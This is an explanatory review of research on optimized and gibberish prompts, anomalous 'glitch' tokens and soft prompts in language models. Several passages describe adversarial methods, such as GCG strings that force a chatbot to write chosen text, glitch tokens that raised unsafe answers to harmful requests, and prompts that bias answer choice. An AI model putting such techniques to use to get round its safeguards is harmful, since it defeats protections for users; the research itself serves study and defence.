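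None of these methods will show a meaning that produces only moderate activations if a meaning that produces stronger ones is always available. To find the weaker meanings, researchers have to read passages from the middle of the activation range as well as the top. For the "example" neuron, that means reading ordinary text with activations below 5.

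## Why do language models respond to strings that people cannot read?

Researchers can also search for a string that makes a language model produce a particular output, such as a correct fact or a chosen sentence. The score f(x) is then the probability that the model gives to that output after the string x. The highest-scoring strings are often gibberish, yet many work better than a sensible request. There are three main possible explanations. The string may contain keywords that point to the right topic, hidden among junk. It may belong to a code that many language models share and people can't read. Or it may exploit an accident in one model's weights, in which case it should be useless on other models.

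### Drawing out facts

In the AutoPrompt experiment on film reviews, the prompt that Shin and colleagues found for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and the blank. Its accuracy was 6 points higher than that of the handwritten prompt, "this movie was". With BERT, the gap was 19 points (82.3 percent against 63.2). The RoBERTa prompt is partly meaningful, since "atmosphere" and "dialogue" are common topics in film reviews and "totally" is a natural word to put before an adjective.

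The same method also produced prompts that got the model to state facts. With these optimized prompts, the model's first answer was right for 43.3 percent of the facts in a standard test, compared with 34.1 percent with the best earlier set of single prompts.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, ran AutoPrompt on the language model OPT-1.3b. For naming the continent a place belongs to, AutoPrompt produced "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", where [X] is the place and [Y] is the word the model has to supply. This prompt did better than reasonable wordings such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". Across 24 kinds of fact, the optimized prompts averaged 46.1 percent accuracy, compared with 28.8 percent for human-written ones.

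The comparison favors the search, which could adapt its prompts to 1,000 example facts of each kind, while people wrote theirs without testing them on this model. "Antarctica" may help by signaling that the answer is a continent. It may also make "Antarctica" a more likely answer, which would raise the score if many of the places in the test are there. But the strings don't supply the facts by themselves. When Kervadec and colleagues repeated the search on three untrained copies of the network, the resulting prompts scored 0 percent in nearly all cases.

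### Drawing out a chosen text

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token strings that would make a chatbot write a given sentence word for word. They took 200 targets each from Wikipedia, news headlines and company e-mails. The table shows how often the search succeeded on two sizes of Llama 2 and of Vicuna, an open chatbot:

| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | E-mails |
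|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The search worked much better on short targets. With targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91 percent of the time on the smaller Vicuna and 71 percent on the smaller Llama. With more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20 percent of the time on the Vicuna model and less than 10 percent on the Llama model. When the target was itself a random string of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

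A related experiment used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search still found strings that made this model write 36 percent of 60 sentences about the books, compared with 66 percent for the original model. So a string works best when the model already assigns the target sentence a fairly high probability, which suggests that the string draws on what the model has learned more than it spells out the sentence.

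In one of the failures, for example, the target sentence called *Moskva* "the second and final studio album" by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The string contained "Mosk", "zweiten" (German for "second"), "finishing", "Russian" and "Studio". Vicuna wrote nearly the right sentence, but the string had not conveyed the group's name, so the model filled in the name of a different Russian band.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, set a harder goal. They wanted a string that leads to the same whole range of answers as an ordinary prompt. If p* is the ordinary prompt and p is the candidate, they measure the KL divergence

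d(p*, p) = average of [log P(answer | p*) − log P(answer | p)],

where the average is over answers that the model writes to p*. It is zero only if both prompts give every answer the same probability. Since the first term doesn't depend on p, the search can ignore it and simply look for the p that makes 100 sampled answers most likely. It never needs to see the original prompt.

For comparison, they showed the same answers to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. Here are two examples with Vicuna:

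| | Prompt | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Describe the star formation process. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 |
| Optimized | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Original | Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |
| Optimized | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

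If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely after the substitute, and a divergence of 16.3 means it is about 12 million times less likely. These ratios apply to entire answers, so the effect of a small change in the request adds up over many tokens. GPT-4's question about soil leaves out the number two, which makes an answer that lists exactly two methods less likely. The gibberish keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and it includes "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

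The search for garbled prompts works much better when it starts from a readable one. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it did about as well as GPT-4, coming closer to the original on 54 of 100 prompts. When it started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on the guess for 92. Melamed and colleagues also limited the search to tokens that occur in an English corpus, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, and the divergence from the original didn't get worse. If the strings relied on a code made of foreign fragments and symbols, removing most of those should have increased the divergence.

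### Keywords, filler and the last token

A keyword doesn't have to come from the target sentence. Cherepanova and Zou's strings shared only about 2 of their 20 tokens with the target, and strings that shared more did not succeed significantly more often. But some strings contained words that indicate the kind of text to write. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which appeared in none of the targets, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title".

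Sometimes a model responds to only a piece of a word. Melamed and colleagues mention "Apoploe vesrreaitais", a phrase that made the image generator DALL-E 2 draw birds. Another researcher pointed out that it resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) tested what each token contributed in 208 strings. Each string had ten tokens and made Pythia-6.9B write the exact words it had written after a Wikipedia passage. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues."

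The researchers first deleted as many tokens as they could without changing the output. This shortened 73 percent of the strings by an average of 2.6 tokens, so roughly a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. The search always fills ten places, even when fewer tokens would produce the same output. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and similar symbols made up 47 percent of the deleted tokens and 24 percent of those that remained.

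They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in turn. An average of 303 substitutes per token left the output unchanged, but the median was only 15. The difference comes from filler tokens, which the researchers could swap for hundreds of unrelated tokens but could not delete. Other tokens accepted only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

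The last token of these strings was the most important by far. Deleting or replacing it almost always changed the output completely. Most neighboring tokens inside the strings never occur side by side in the Pile, but the last token and the first token of the output occur together about as often as neighboring tokens in ordinary text. Prompts written by people show the same dependence on the final word.

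Swapping a keyword can also change the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". But only 3 percent of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one 59 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the original token.

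### Deleting and reordering tokens

Optimized strings break easily. Deleting or replacing one random token stopped more than 70 percent of Cherepanova and Zou's successful strings from working, and changing the positions of four tokens stopped more than 95 percent. Removing the punctuation stopped 97 percent of the strings for Llama 2. This looks like evidence that the strings work through an accident of the model's weights, because a string that worked by conveying a topic should still work without its punctuation.

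However, in this test a string counts as broken if even one word of the target changes. The result also fits the deletion experiment on Pythia, because if about a fifth of the tokens are useless, deleting one at random should break about four strings in five.

Ordinary prompts have more tokens that can be removed without changing the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues removed an average of 61 percent of the tokens from the Wikipedia passages, and Pythia still wrote the same continuation. About 15 of 39 tokens remained, often as a telegraphic list that is hard to read. Input reduction had a similar effect on texts given to classifiers. A natural prompt therefore seems to contain a small set of tokens that determines the output, along with other words that matter to human readers, and the search finds something like that small set without the other words.

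The order of the tokens in these strings matters, not just the keywords they contain. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and compared the outputs before and after using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share (1 means identical). The average score fell to 0.03, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. Shortened natural prompts scored just as low when shuffled, at 0.02 and 0.03. Part of the drop, however, comes from breaking up words that consist of several tokens.

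How much order matters also depends on the model. Melamed and colleagues compared 100 natural prompts with their optimized substitutes and found that shuffling affected the natural prompt more in practically all pairs with the Pythia models, but in only 25 with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. If all models shared a language, the effect of order would presumably vary less between them.

Replacing tokens with a placeholder for "unknown" generally affected the optimized prompts more than the natural ones, and Melamed and colleagues conclude that even the odd-looking tokens matter. This is compatible with the results on filler. A filler token has to be there, and many other tokens could replace it, but a rarely used placeholder may not work.

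### Different pathways or filtered noise?

Kervadec and colleagues compared which neurons each kind of prompt activated in the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could distinguish prompts written by a person from those written by a program using the activations in any layer. Human and optimized prompts did not tend to activate the same neurons even when they led to the same answers.

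The researchers then picked out neurons that were typical of either human or optimized prompts and strongly affected the output. In the smaller of their two models, the neurons typical of human prompts responded to words such as "noticed", "why" and "really", while those typical of optimized prompts responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". Kervadec and colleagues tentatively conclude that the model has developed a separate pathway for unnatural language.

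This last analysis relies on only four neurons per model for the optimized prompts, although the researchers report similar results with looser criteria and more neurons. The low overlap is firmer evidence, but it also has a more ordinary explanation, since strings full of symbols and code fragments will activate neurons that detect symbols and code, whatever else the model does with them. The overlap also tended to be higher in the larger model.

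Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that models filter out the noise and recover the meaning from the words that are left. Their search starts with an ordinary text S, shuffles its words and inserts exclamation marks. It then swaps tokens to find the string x that maximizes

Σ log P(S | x, task),

summed over two language models and several tasks, such as translating x back into natural language. "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" became a string of code, German word endings and fragments in which "stock", "Inc." and "20%" are still visible.

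Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and measured how far the model's final vector moved. Removing words from the original text usually moved it more than removing the added junk. They also added a question about the text and compared the model's internal vectors for the garbled and original versions. These vectors became more alike as the model processed the question, especially at words related to the text. The question apparently helps the model connect the scattered keywords.

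The search begins with the original words, so it isn't surprising that they matter most. Duan and colleagues ran a better test by barring those words, and the results were much worse. This is strong evidence that the model relies on keywords, and against a private vocabulary that can replace them. Filtering is also compatible with the low overlap in neurons, since the junk can activate many neurons without determining the answer.

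### Transfer between models

A string that works because of a quirk in one model should fail on others. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts optimized for the smaller Vicuna to other chatbots and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 3. Vicuna got the top rating on 71 prompts, Google's Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku on 54 and 36. But all of these prompts started as readable guesses by GPT-4, and a person could probably also tell that "aerate soil kar két waysierno" is about soil. The prompts may work on other models because of words that the search left in place.

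In searches that started from arbitrary tokens on Pythia models of different sizes, prompts found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer from smaller to larger models was worse. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so this doesn't show that unrelated models interpret such prompts in the same way.

Duan and colleagues tested their strings on five models that had played no part in the search, including GPT-4o. The models answered questions about short texts, either invented facts or simple arithmetic problems:

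| Version of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Optimized string | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with symbols added | 54% | 27% |

The optimized strings did much better on both tests than the shuffled version, even though it contains every keyword, so the search must add something else that helps unrelated models. The addition may be partly word order, since the string about GoldMine has "The", "stock" and "price" back in sequence, or extra hints, such as "GM" before "Inc." Neither explanation requires a non-human language. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier finding, consistent with this, that the optimized prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on their order.

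### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers after converting the instructions, but not the answers, into optimized strings. In direct comparisons with models trained on the readable instructions, the resulting models won 49.8 percent of the time for Llama 3 8B, 47.1 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2 percent for Llama 3 70B. These are average scores on a collection of other tests:

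| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Optimized strings | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

A model can learn a lot from good answers alone. Leaving out the instructions lowered Gemma's score by only 2.3 points, so equal performance with garbled instructions is weak evidence that it understood them. The evidence is stronger for the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored almost 12 points higher with the optimized strings than with no instructions. It must have extracted much of the instructions' meaning from the strings.

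In another experiment, models trained on garbled arithmetic problems solved 31.8 percent of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6 percent for models trained on the readable versions. The strings therefore have regularities that a model can learn. These regularities are the closest thing to a shared code in these experiments, but they could come from the search itself, which always begins with shuffled words and exclamation marks. A model may just get better at ignoring the kind of junk the search adds.

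### Irrelevant and gibberish instructions

A prompt can also help without containing any visible information about the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write readable instructions about personas, rituals and styles unrelated to the questions. A filter rejected any that used words related to the task. The researchers kept the five instructions that led to the most correct answers, had the language model vary them, and repeated this for three rounds.

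Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2 percent accuracy on seven tests with the best irrelevant prompts. A method that writes prompts for each task reached 68.0 percent, and the best general-purpose prompt reached 60.1 percent. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came within about a percentage point of the best alternative but did not beat it.

Most of these prompts did not transfer to other tests. The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo scored 89.7 percent on arithmetic problems with a prompt found on that test, but 14.2 percent with a prompt found on medical exam questions. The drop is probably due to the form of the answer. The medical test is multiple choice, and a prompt that encourages the model to pick an option would ruin its answers to questions that ask for a number. When the search used all seven tests at once, it found a single prompt for Qwen3.5-27B that did as well on average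 as the seven separate ones. The prompts may mainly affect how a model lays out its answer, which would help with many subjects.

Batorski and colleagues then had the generator write gibberish, with just enough English to specify the format of the answer. They tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, in two ways. One search looked for prompts that raise accuracy, and the other for prompts that make the model always choose option A:

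| Model | Accuracy: irrelevant prompt | Accuracy: gibberish | Option A: irrelevant prompt | Option A: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.2% | 29.3% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9% | 29.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 33.3% | 35.6% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.4% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

According to the paper, gibberish matches or exceeds the readable prompts on accuracy, but it was slightly better on two models and slightly worse on the other two. The smaller models weren't far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The gibberish still contained readable instructions about the format, which may account for most of its accuracy.

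Readable prompts were clearly better at making the models choose option A, especially with Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers had asked the generator for prompts about primacy, so the prompts contained a hint about being first even though they never mentioned the options.

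## What are anomalous tokens, and where do they come from?

Most vocabularies contain some tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training data. These are called anomalous tokens, or often glitch tokens. When a user asks a model to repeat one, the model may output an unrelated word or even an insult. Anomalous tokens matter for optimized inputs because a search can pick any token in the vocabulary, including those whose effects training had little influence on.

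### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these tokens by accident. They were developing a search for prompts that make a GPT model produce a chosen word, and wanted to know whether tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. They clustered the embeddings and looked up the token closest to the center of each cluster. The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept coming up whatever the cluster was about.

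Many of these tokens lie close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which probably explains why they came up so often. An ordinary token differs from its cluster's center in many small ways, and over hundreds of dimensions these differences add up to a large distance. A token with no distinctive content can be closer to that center than the cluster's own members are.

ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model gave stranger replies, such as "I can't hear you" and "You're a jerk". Some of its answers changed between identical runs at temperature 0, a setting that should always give the same output. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors could change which one the model produced.

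They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary and asked ChatGPT to repeat the few thousand suspicious ones in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens. About 133 of them caused the strange behavior, and the other 241 were mostly fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

### How a token ends up under-trained

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that these tokens had played very little part in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested this idea on a wide range of models. The process works like this:

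1. Developers build the tokenizer from one corpus. Byte-pair encoding turns any string that is frequent enough there into a token, even if all its occurrences come from one place.
2. They train the model on another corpus, or on a filtered version of the first. If the string's source is missing, the token hardly ever appears.
3. Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. The embedding of an absent token therefore stays at its random starting values, or shrinks toward zero if the developers use weight decay.

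Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. If the factor were 0.99997, for example, an unused embedding would shrink to 5 percent of its original length after 100,000 steps.

GPT-4 misread the token " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison suggests that the token comes from a single Reddit user, davidjl123, who wrote 163,477 posts on a forum devoted to counting. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to one document that repeated a very long variable name. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that variable names and their parts make up 44 percent of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens and attributes this to overfitting on large code repositories.

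Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary that the tokenizer rarely uses. For example, it builds " TheNitromeFan" from " TheNitrome", and " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary afterward.

Land and Bartolo's results support the explanation that a mismatch between the two corpora is a major cause. These five models all have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
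|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's, with different training data | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | Built from the model's own training data | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, with different training data | 178 |

The counts are by far the lowest where the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same corpus, but this isn't a controlled experiment because the models also differ in size and training settings. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

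A shared corpus doesn't completely remove the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers built from the same text, with the same first 90 percent of the vocabulary. One filled the last 10 percent with more word pieces, and the other with multi-word phrases. The model that used phrases had far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. Rare word pieces at the end of the vocabulary therefore seem to be a source of under-trained tokens too.

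### Detecting under-trained tokens

If a model has separate tables for input and output embeddings, the simplest warning sign is a short input embedding. This doesn't work for models that use one table for both, because training changes the output embeddings at every step. The model raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. If h is the model's final vector and p the probability it gave to a wrong token, plain gradient descent changes that token's output embedding by

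−(learning rate) · p · h.

A token that never appears receives only changes of this kind, so the output embeddings of all unused tokens drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders. If u is this average and e is another token's output embedding, they compute

cosine distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|).

A distance near 0 suggests that the model has hardly seen the token.

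They then test the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary, using repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent on every prompt. They checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is public. The warning signs correlated closely with how often each token appeared in that data, and the 2 percent shortlist contained about 92 percent of the tokens that failed when they tested nearly the whole vocabulary.

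Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, detect glitch tokens using their tendency to cluster in embedding space. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, run a gradient-guided search for tokens that maximize the entropy of the model's predictions. This is activation maximization with the model's uncertainty as the score. They report that, on ten models, it found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods.

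Unusual weights alone don't prove that a token causes problems. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) looks for candidate anomalous tokens without running the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the tokens it scored lowest were mostly single characters and control characters, which the paper describes as redundant entries rather than typical glitch tokens.

### How many tokens are affected?

Land and Bartolo found that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, report 11.9 to 19.5 percent for ten models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition, as the results for two versions of Llama with vocabularies of the same size suggest:

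| Test | Model | Tokens that fail | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in repetitive prompts | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% |
| Repeat the token | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Repeat and spell it | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Repeat it, spell it and count its characters | Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The last three rows use Tang and colleagues' tests, in which a token fails if the model gets any of the listed tasks wrong. The count therefore includes many tokens that would seem harmless in ordinary use, such as "rastructure", a fragment of "Infrastructure". When repetition is the only task, the share of tokens that fail is 6.8 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and 8.3 percent for the larger Gemma 4 model.

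Tang and colleagues also tested whether the token or the text was the problem by replacing each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. For example, a model described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game when it received the word as one token, but correctly described it as an icon library when it received the replacement tokens. Replacements fixed 85 percent of the glitch tokens on average.

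This shows that the choice of token often matters, but not that under-training causes 85 percent of the failures. The program tried up to eight replacements for each token and kept the best. Undoing the last merge fixed only 38 to 44 percent on the three models where this was tried. Some ways of splitting a word may also make it easier to spell or count, even if the original token is well trained.

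### GPT-5 and newer models

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, or 0.5 percent of the 201,088 tokens listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. Nearly all were reserved tokens or single bytes, so by this measure the models have almost no under-trained tokens that stand for real text.

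But GPT-5, which uses the same basic vocabulary, still failed on some real words. When Finke asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The similar meaning suggests that the model had learned something about the token, but not enough to reproduce it.

Many odd tokens in gpt-oss, including advertising phrases from Chinese gambling and pornographic websites, have unusually long embeddings. GPT-5 and gpt-oss could translate only some of the Chinese ones, while Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always translated them correctly. Embedding length is therefore not a reliable warning sign for these models. A reader of Finke's article pointed out that many factors affect embedding length, including whether the model uses the same embedding table for input and output.

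Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite weaker evidence for these models. The evidence for GPT-6 is a user's report of an endless repetition loop, which could have other causes, and the evidence for Claude Opus 5 is a prompt made of common words.

### Ordinary tokens in strange places

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5 is given the prompt "see the below", followed by a dash on its own line, it often responds with text that reads like the rest of the user's message. Given "see the math proof below", the model writes a proof. One commenter got the effect in about 70 percent of attempts, while others could not reproduce it.

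Dashes alone can apparently do the same. The blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes 649 trials with punctuation. The trials were prompted by a user's suggestion that a row of spaced dashes makes the model treat the user's turn as unfinished.

These tokens are very common, so their embeddings are unlikely to be the problem. Documents often contain "see the below" followed by more text, but chat messages rarely end with it. The model has probably learned what the tokens mean but responds to them as it would in the middle of a document.

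Moving a token to another context can help distinguish the two cases. An under-trained token should cause trouble in most sentences, while a dash causes trouble only in unusual positions. The trouble from an under-trained token should also often disappear when other tokens spell the same text. Fragments such as "bsite" are an intermediate case, because the model knows them as part of a longer word but rarely sees them alone.

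### Do searches pick under-trained tokens?

Training has corrected the effect of an ordinary token in thousands of contexts, but the effect of an untrained token depends on leftover random values and on how the network extrapolates. That effect could be large and unrelated to the token's text. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of these requests, compared with 6.1 percent when other tokens spelling the same text replaced the glitch tokens. An attacker's search could exploit this difference.

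A search over token sequences can also use unreachable tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from typed text. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) tests for these by converting a token to text, tokenizing that text, and checking whether the same token comes back. The test has to allow for tokenizers such as Llama 3's, which can produce some tokens without the usual merges. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 unreachable and clearly untrained emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models.

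But searches guided by gradients may not favor under-trained tokens. If a token's embedding is almost zero, GCG's estimate for swapping it in is about −(old embedding) · g, where g is the gradient, so all such tokens get nearly the same estimate. A token reaches the top of the shortlist when its embedding has a large positive dot product with g, which a near-zero embedding can't have. The odd tokens with long embeddings in gpt-oss could reach it more easily.

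Under-trained tokens sometimes appear in optimized strings. Land and Bartolo note that several under-trained tokens in Llama 2, such as " Mediabestanden", had already appeared in work by Geiping and colleagues on steering model outputs. The name of a reserved token also appeared in some of the gibberish that reward models scored highly.

No one seems to have published a count of anomalous tokens across a large set of optimized strings, and any such count would depend heavily on the definition of "anomalous". A random string of 20 tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary has an 8 percent chance of containing at least one of the 556 tokens in the table's first row, and a 98 percent chance of containing at least one of the 22,026 in the last row. Finding a glitch token in an optimized string therefore means little unless such tokens appear more often in optimized strings than in random ones.

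Searches can produce gibberish without under-trained tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues found unreadable strings for a Pythia model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 under-trained tokens in a Pythia model of about the same size. Melamed and colleagues' search worked just as well when they restricted it to tokens from an English corpus.

Some search programs now exclude under-trained tokens. Vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation for one such program, explains that choosing a glitch token can make the model produce random noise, which wastes a step of the search.

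## What changes when the input can be any vector?

The first layer of a language model receives vectors, and anyone who has the model's weights can feed it vectors that don't match any token. Gradient ascent then works as it does on images, without the swaps and shortlists that a search over tokens needs. The resulting vectors can outperform any human-written prompt for the same task. But they don't correspond to any text, and replacing them with the nearest tokens usually loses the gain.

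### Prompt tuning

The standard method, prompt tuning, comes from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. The model's weights stay fixed throughout:

1. Create a few vectors, each as long as a token embedding, and set them to random values or to the embeddings of ordinary tokens.
2. Put them in front of the embeddings of the input text.
3. Compute the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and its gradient with respect to the added vectors.
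4. Adjust only those vectors, and repeat with new examples.

The result is a continuous prompt, also called a soft prompt. In the largest version of Google's T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, prompts of 100 vectors did as well with this model as retraining all its weights, and even a single vector gave strong results. Smaller models needed longer prompts, and for them retraining all the weights worked better than using a soft prompt.

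### A sketch in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings have only two entries, and that a prompt consisting of one vector (a, b) scores

10 − ½(a − 4)² − 2(b − 3)².

The vocabulary has three tokens, with invented positions:

| Prompt | Position | Distance from the best vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vector | (4, 3) | 0 | 10 |
| good | (2, 0) | 3.6 | −10 |
| film | (0, 2) | 4.1 | 0 |
| the | (0, 0) | 5.0 | −16 |

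Gradient ascent ends at (4, 3), far from all three tokens, because the score has no term that favors points near a token. Rounding to the nearest token gives "good" and lowers the score by 20 points. "Film" is farther away but would have scored higher, because the score falls faster along the second coordinate than along the first.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, which leaves much more empty space between tokens. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that a language model receives only token embeddings during training, so its response to the points between them may be very irregular.

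How far the vectors move during training varies between models. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts that started from randomly chosen token embeddings. In five of six models, the median cosine similarity between a trained vector and its starting token was 0.25 to 0.34, an angle of 70 to 76 degrees. In the sixth, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, it was 0.999, an angle of less than 3 degrees.

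### Reading the nearest words

One way to interpret a continuous prompt is to look up the tokens closest to each vector. Lester and colleagues found that the five nearest tokens were usually related, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", which wasn't the case for random vectors. In one set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth concerned nature or science, and prompts for that set often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their nearest words. But the nearest words made little sense when read in order.

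Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that such readings can be completely wrong. They trained prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 while pulling each prompt toward an unrelated text. Their program minimized

(error on the task) + 0.01 · (squared distance from the text's embeddings, per token).

There were 62 of these texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences from the Pile. The search started from the text's own embeddings. The last column of the table measures how many words the nearest-token reading shares with the chosen text:

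| Task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt pulled toward a text | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer to a question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On the first four tasks, the prompts lost at most 1.3 points of accuracy and matched the chosen text at least 94 percent of the time, which typically means one word was wrong. One prompt for rating film reviews read as a line of computer code. Prompts trained to match a correct description of their task did no better than prompts trained to match irrelevant text. Only very short prompts matched the chosen text poorly, with an overlap below 60 percent at four tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy, with the relative loss falling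 from 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent in the largest.

The two-dimensional sketch shows why this is possible. Every point where a is greater than both 1 and b is closer to "good" than to the other tokens. This region is unbounded and includes the best vector for the task. A different task with its best vector at (3, −4) would also give the reading "good". In a real model, each token has a region like this at every position in the prompt, and the many layers above can turn small differences within a region into large differences in behavior.

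Some of the few words that didn't match seem related to the task. In prompts for rating film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and the word "terrible" appeared in the line of code. A prompt for sorting news included "Messi". These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a nearest-word reading can contain a clue to the task, as Lester and colleagues found. But a reader who didn't know the task would probably dismiss "terrible" as noise and look for the prompt's meaning in the rest of the sentence.

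Khashabi and colleagues set out to make misleading prompts, so their results don't show that ordinary training produces them. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that it often does. In each of their six models, 84 to 100 percent of the trained vectors were still closer to their starting token than to any other, even where training had turned them by 70 degrees. Since the starting tokens were random, replacing each vector with its nearest word gives mostly random words.

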